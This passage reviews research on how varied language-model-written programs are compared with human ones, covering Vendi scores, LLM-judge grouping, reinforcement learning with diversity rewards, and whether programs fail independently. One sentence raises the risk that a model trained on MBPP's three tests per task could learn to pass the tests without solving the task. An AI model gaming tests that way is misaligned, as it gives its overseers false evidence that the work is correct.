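Each model wrote 50 programs per test problem, and the researchers scored the correct ones. The human solutions had an average Vendi score of 14.27. The most diverse model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84.

According to the paper's abstract, model-written code captures about 31% of human diversity, but Gemini's score of 4.84 is 34% of the human score of 14.27. The 31% probably comes from comparing equally large sets. Larger sets tend to score higher, and Gemini had about 43 correct solutions per problem, while the human sets had about 27. With equally large sets, the scores are 4.18 and 13.29, a ratio of 31%.

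The table gives more scores for sets of the same size. In *verbalized sampling*, one prompt asks for five solutions at once. In *iterative prompting*, the model sees its earlier solutions and has to write one that uses a fundamentally different approach.

| Model and prompt | Programs compared per problem | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 |
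| Gemma 4 31B, plain | 24.7 | 4.14 | 13.15 |
| Gemma 4 31B, higher temperature | 24.7 | 4.58 | 13.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B, verbalized | 24.4 | 7.45 | 13.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B, iterative | 24.9 | 8.83 | 13.31 |
| Phi-4, plain | 18.5 | 3.22 | 8.79 |
| Phi-4, iterative | 16.7 | 4.16 | 8.01 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, plain | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 |

Each row covers only the problems that the model solved at least twice, so the human scores vary from row to row and the ratios are hard to compare between models. Qwen2.5-0.5B reaches 85% of the human score, but only on 49 problems and with about eight programs per problem.

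Asking for something different helped far more than raising the temperature. On 412 problems for which both Gemma and people had at least 25 correct solutions, this iterative prompting reached 70.5% of the human score. The researchers ran ten separate chains of five programs, each without access to the others' programs. The chains may therefore have repeated the same few methods, and one longer chain might have found more.

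Combining plain samples from all 24 models gave a score of 6.69, less than Gemma alone achieved with iterative prompting for sets of the same size. One reason is that models tend to prefer the same solutions. When one of a problem's two reference methods was more popular among people, models usually favoured it too (correlation 0.70).

Jangra and Muresan also gave models the labels of a reference solution and asked for a program that followed them. When the labels described the approach a model normally took, 94% of its programs had a matching paradigm, compared with 35% when they described the other approach, up from 15% without the labels. In the study of prompts, naming the algorithm worked almost every time, but the algorithms were famous ones for textbook problems. Given a label such as "greedy", the model still has to work out a greedy method for the problem, and there may be only a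 few that work.

The comparison favours people in at least two ways. A human set probably contains the work of many programmers with different habits, while most of the model sets come from a single model. The pooled score of 6.69 is arguably a fairer comparison. The benchmark also includes only problems for which the judges found two different human solutions, so it leaves out problems that nearly everyone solves the same way. Jangra and Muresan do not explain how they chose about 26 human solutions per problem from a much larger number. If they favoured dissimilar solutions, that would raise the human score further.

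### How good the similarity score is

Jangra and Muresan tested the trained embedding model on 700 pairs that six commercial language models had judged. They report an AUC of 0.727, which means that, given one pair judged different and one judged the same, the embedding model gives the different pair the lower similarity about 73% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The dependency graphs did worse than the embedding model, with an AUC of 0.577.

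No person checked the judges' ratings, so they may be wrong too. The six models mostly agreed on which pairs differed more, but they used different thresholds for rating a pair "different". They may also make the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not remove.

The researchers also tried the embedding model on the 30 pairs of Python programs from the BehaveSim study. It gave rewrites of the same method an average similarity of 0.87 and different methods 0.65, so it can tell the two groups apart to some extent. But it gave 0.93 to pairs with similar code and different behaviour, which is a sign that it still relies heavily on how the code looks. (Jangra and Muresan also doubt that all of those pairs are really different algorithms.)

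With these similarities, the Vendi score is a poor count of algorithms. Twenty-five rewrites of one method, with a similarity of 0.87 to one another, would score 2.2 instead of 1. Twenty-five different methods, with a similarity of 0.65 to one another, would score 5.5 instead of 25.

The paper's figures also seem inconsistent. It gives the average distance between two human solutions as 0.374. If that is cosine distance, the average similarity is 0.626. The largest eigenvalue is at least the average of all entries in the similarity table, which is 0.64 for 27 programs. The other 26 eigenvalues therefore sum to at most 0.36, so the score cannot exceed about 6.2. Averaging over many problems loosens this limit, but probably not as far as 14.27. Either the distance is on another scale or one of the figures is wrong.

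All the measures in the paper agree that the human solutions are more varied, but they disagree about how much more. This table shows each model's diversity as a share of the human figure:

| Measure | Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | Gemma 4 31B, iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, equal numbers | 31% | 66% |
| Average distance between embeddings | 47% | 82% |
| Average distance between dependency graphs | 21% | 39% |

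The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

### Sorting programs into groups

In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct approach, using a language model to sort programs into groups. Their software picks a correct program at random and asks a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, whether each remaining program uses similar logic or a novel approach. It groups the similar programs with the first, then repeats the process with the rest.

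The number of groups can depend on which program comes first. If the judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C, starting from B gives one group and starting from A gives two. Blass and colleagues described this failure of transitivity.

If N programs form groups of sizes s₁, …, s_M, the expected number of groups in a random sample of K programs is

$$\mathrm{DA@}K = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-s_m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}\right)$$

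Each term is the probability that the sample includes at least one program from that group, calculated as in pass@k. For groups of six, three and one, two programs drawn at random represent 0.87 + 0.53 + 0.20 = 1.6 groups on average. Lee and colleagues also calculate an effective number of algorithms from the groups' shares, which is 2.45 for these groups. It equals the Vendi score when all similarities are 0 or 1.

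On problems from two contest sites, the effective number ranged from 2.1 to 2.8 for people and from 1.1 to 1.4 for GPT-4o, depending on site and difficulty. GPT-4o wrote only 20 programs per problem, and small samples miss rare methods. But the human sets from Codeforces, one of the two sites, were no larger on average, and their effective number was still at least 2.2.

People's programs are therefore more varied in both studies, but their effective number is about two in one and 14 in the other. Some of the gap arises because *DivAlgo* selected problems with clearly different solutions, but most of it probably comes from the measures. Sorting programs into groups leaves out any difference that the judge considers minor, while a Vendi score built on embeddings rises a little with every difference.

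*Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?* (Chon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had GPT-4 rate the similarity of two programs from 1 to 5. The scale matters here too, because programs with the same core algorithm can get anything from 2 to 5, depending on how much else differs. An average rating therefore mixes method with style.

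### Whether people agree with the judge

Lee and colleagues give an example of the judge's inconsistent verdicts. The problem asks how many three-digit passwords one can make with the digits from 1 to N. A program can either calculate the answer, N³, or list all the passwords and count them. When a program listed the passwords by looping over the digits, the judge labeled it novel compared with the formula. When another program listed them with a library function, the judge labeled it similar to the formula because both count the same passwords, which is a comparison of the programs' purpose rather than their method.

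Lee and colleagues then asked eight students about 60 of the judge's verdicts. They sorted the pairs by edit distance, the number of characters one would have to change to turn one program into the other:

| Edit distance | Verdicts accepted | Agreement between people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 91% | not given |
| 101 to 500 | 78% | 0.58 |
| More than 500 | 72% | 0.25 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects agreement for chance. If p_o is the share of cases in which two people agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

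$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two people who each accepted 72% of the verdicts at random would agree about 60% of the time. A kappa of 0.25 means they actually agreed about 70% of the time, only slightly more than chance. Lee and colleagues explain that people have different ideas of what counts as the same logic. For example, people disagree about whether breadth-first and depth-first search are the same way of exploring a network.

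The acceptance rates probably overstate the judge's accuracy. The students read the judge's reasoning and wrote "Agree" or "Disagree" rather than labeling the pairs themselves, so a plausible explanation may have persuaded some who would otherwise have given a different answer.

Jangra and Muresan cite this study as a reason for using model judges, since two C++ solutions in their collection are on average at least 1,800 characters apart. But if people disagree because they have different standards, a model judge applies only one of them, and users may not know which. AlgoVeri's judge had less of this problem because it compared each program with a named algorithm.

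### Training on tests and repeated programs

Comparing code with a plagiarism detector takes far fewer resources. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) use one called JPlag to find out whether training on test results makes a model repeat itself. JPlag turns each program into a list of symbols for its kinds of statement, ignoring names, comments and layout, and then finds the stretches that two programs share. The researchers define the diversity of a set of programs as 1 minus the average similarity of all its pairs.

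In a task to find the largest number in a mixed list, two programs that differ mainly in variable names have a similarity of 1.00. A program that keeps the largest value so far and one that first collects all the numbers have a similarity of 0.68.

Le Bronnec and colleagues trained three small open models by reinforcement learning on three collections of problems, using several kinds of reward. The standard reward goes to every program that passes the tests. Another is designed to improve pass@k and gives a program credit only if its whole group would have failed without it. When two programs in a group pass, neither gets credit, so a model gains less by repeating a solution that already works. A third adds the group's JPlag diversity to the standard reward, which penalises repetition directly.

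The table compares the models before and after training, over 2,745 combinations of model and problem. The changes in pass rate are in percentage points.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Diversity fell | Diversity rose | Average change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passing program | +9.5 | +11.5 | 57.2% | 36.1% | −0.046 |
| Pass@k | +4.5 | +11.3 | 32.4% | 66.9% | +0.123 |
| Each passing program, plus diversity | +16.4 | +19.7 | 22.6% | 77.4% | +0.298 |

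Training on test results alone therefore tends to make a model repeat implementations more often, but the average effect is small and diversity rose in more than a third of cases. Penalising repetition reversed the effect and improved the pass rates. The improvement was largest on MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, where pass@10 for Qwen3-8B was 88.0% with the standard reward and 98.5% with the penalty. On the two sets of contest problems, the model's pass@10 rose from 48.2% to 55.5% and from 33.5% to 35.8%.

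The reward still has to include the tests. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, the programs became very different from each other and stopped working.

Some of the new variety comes from different methods. On a task that asks whether any of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, the programs included a recursive search and two kinds of dynamic programming. But JPlag also separates programs that implement the same method in different ways, as Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge. When they grouped Qwen3-8B's correct MBPP programs by similarity, the effective number of groups rose from 17 with the standard reward to 81 with the penalty. Few short exercises have 81 methods, so most of the increase must come from how the programs are written.

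The better pass rates don't prove that the models learned new algorithms either. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B on MBPP, the researchers penalised programs only for sharing words and symbols. This raised pass@10 from 85.3% to 96.3%, most of the way to the 98.9% that the JPlag penalty achieved. MBPP also has only three tests per task, so a model that tries many variations could learn to satisfy the tests without solving the task. Le Bronnec and colleagues mention this risk in general terms but do not report results on stronger tests.

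### Whether different programs fail separately

Engineers who run several programs side by side want them to fail on different inputs, but using different methods does not guarantee this. A programmer who thinks that "up to n" leaves out n might write either a loop that stops at n − 1 or the formula n(n − 1)/2, and both return the same wrong answer for every n above 0.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how often model-written programs fail together. They had 12 models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem, plus edge cases such as the largest allowed input.

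If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independent failures would overlap on F₁F₂/T tests on average. The researchers divide the difference between the actual overlap O and this number by its standard deviation:

$$Z = \frac{O - F_1F_2/T}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_1F_2(T-F_1)(T-F_2)}{T^2(T-1)}}}$$

If two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected overlap is 0.9. If they fail the same three, Z is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independent programs would. Some of those pairs may not contain the same mistake, because the formula ignores the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, that some tests are harder for every program.

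Choosing an answer by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the percentages were 27% and 24%. A prompt that asked for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to how similar the programs looked or how often they failed together.

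Almeida and colleagues had the advantage of thousands of programs that people wrote before language models existed. They measured how many times less often a pair fails than a single program, counting a failure only when both programs fail. If each program fails on 1 input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 100 million, a 10,000-fold improvement. The table gives results for two of their problems:

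| Pair | 3n+1 (one program fails 1 in 10,000) | Factovisors (one program fails 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs by people | 168 | 212 |
| Two programs by models | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both problems, probably because people and models find different inputs hard. On 3n+1, for instance, people's programs failed about 43% of the time on three-quarters of the tests, while programs by commercial models failed those tests about 2.5% of the time. Neither study sorted its programs by algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from different methods and how much from different mistakes.

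A few mixed pairs did better than independence would predict. On the 3n+1 problem, pairing a human program with one by an open model improved reliability 2.9 million-fold, at a failure rate where independence would give a 100,000-fold improvement. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive, because the open models' programs failed often and the human program supplied almost all of the pair's reliability.
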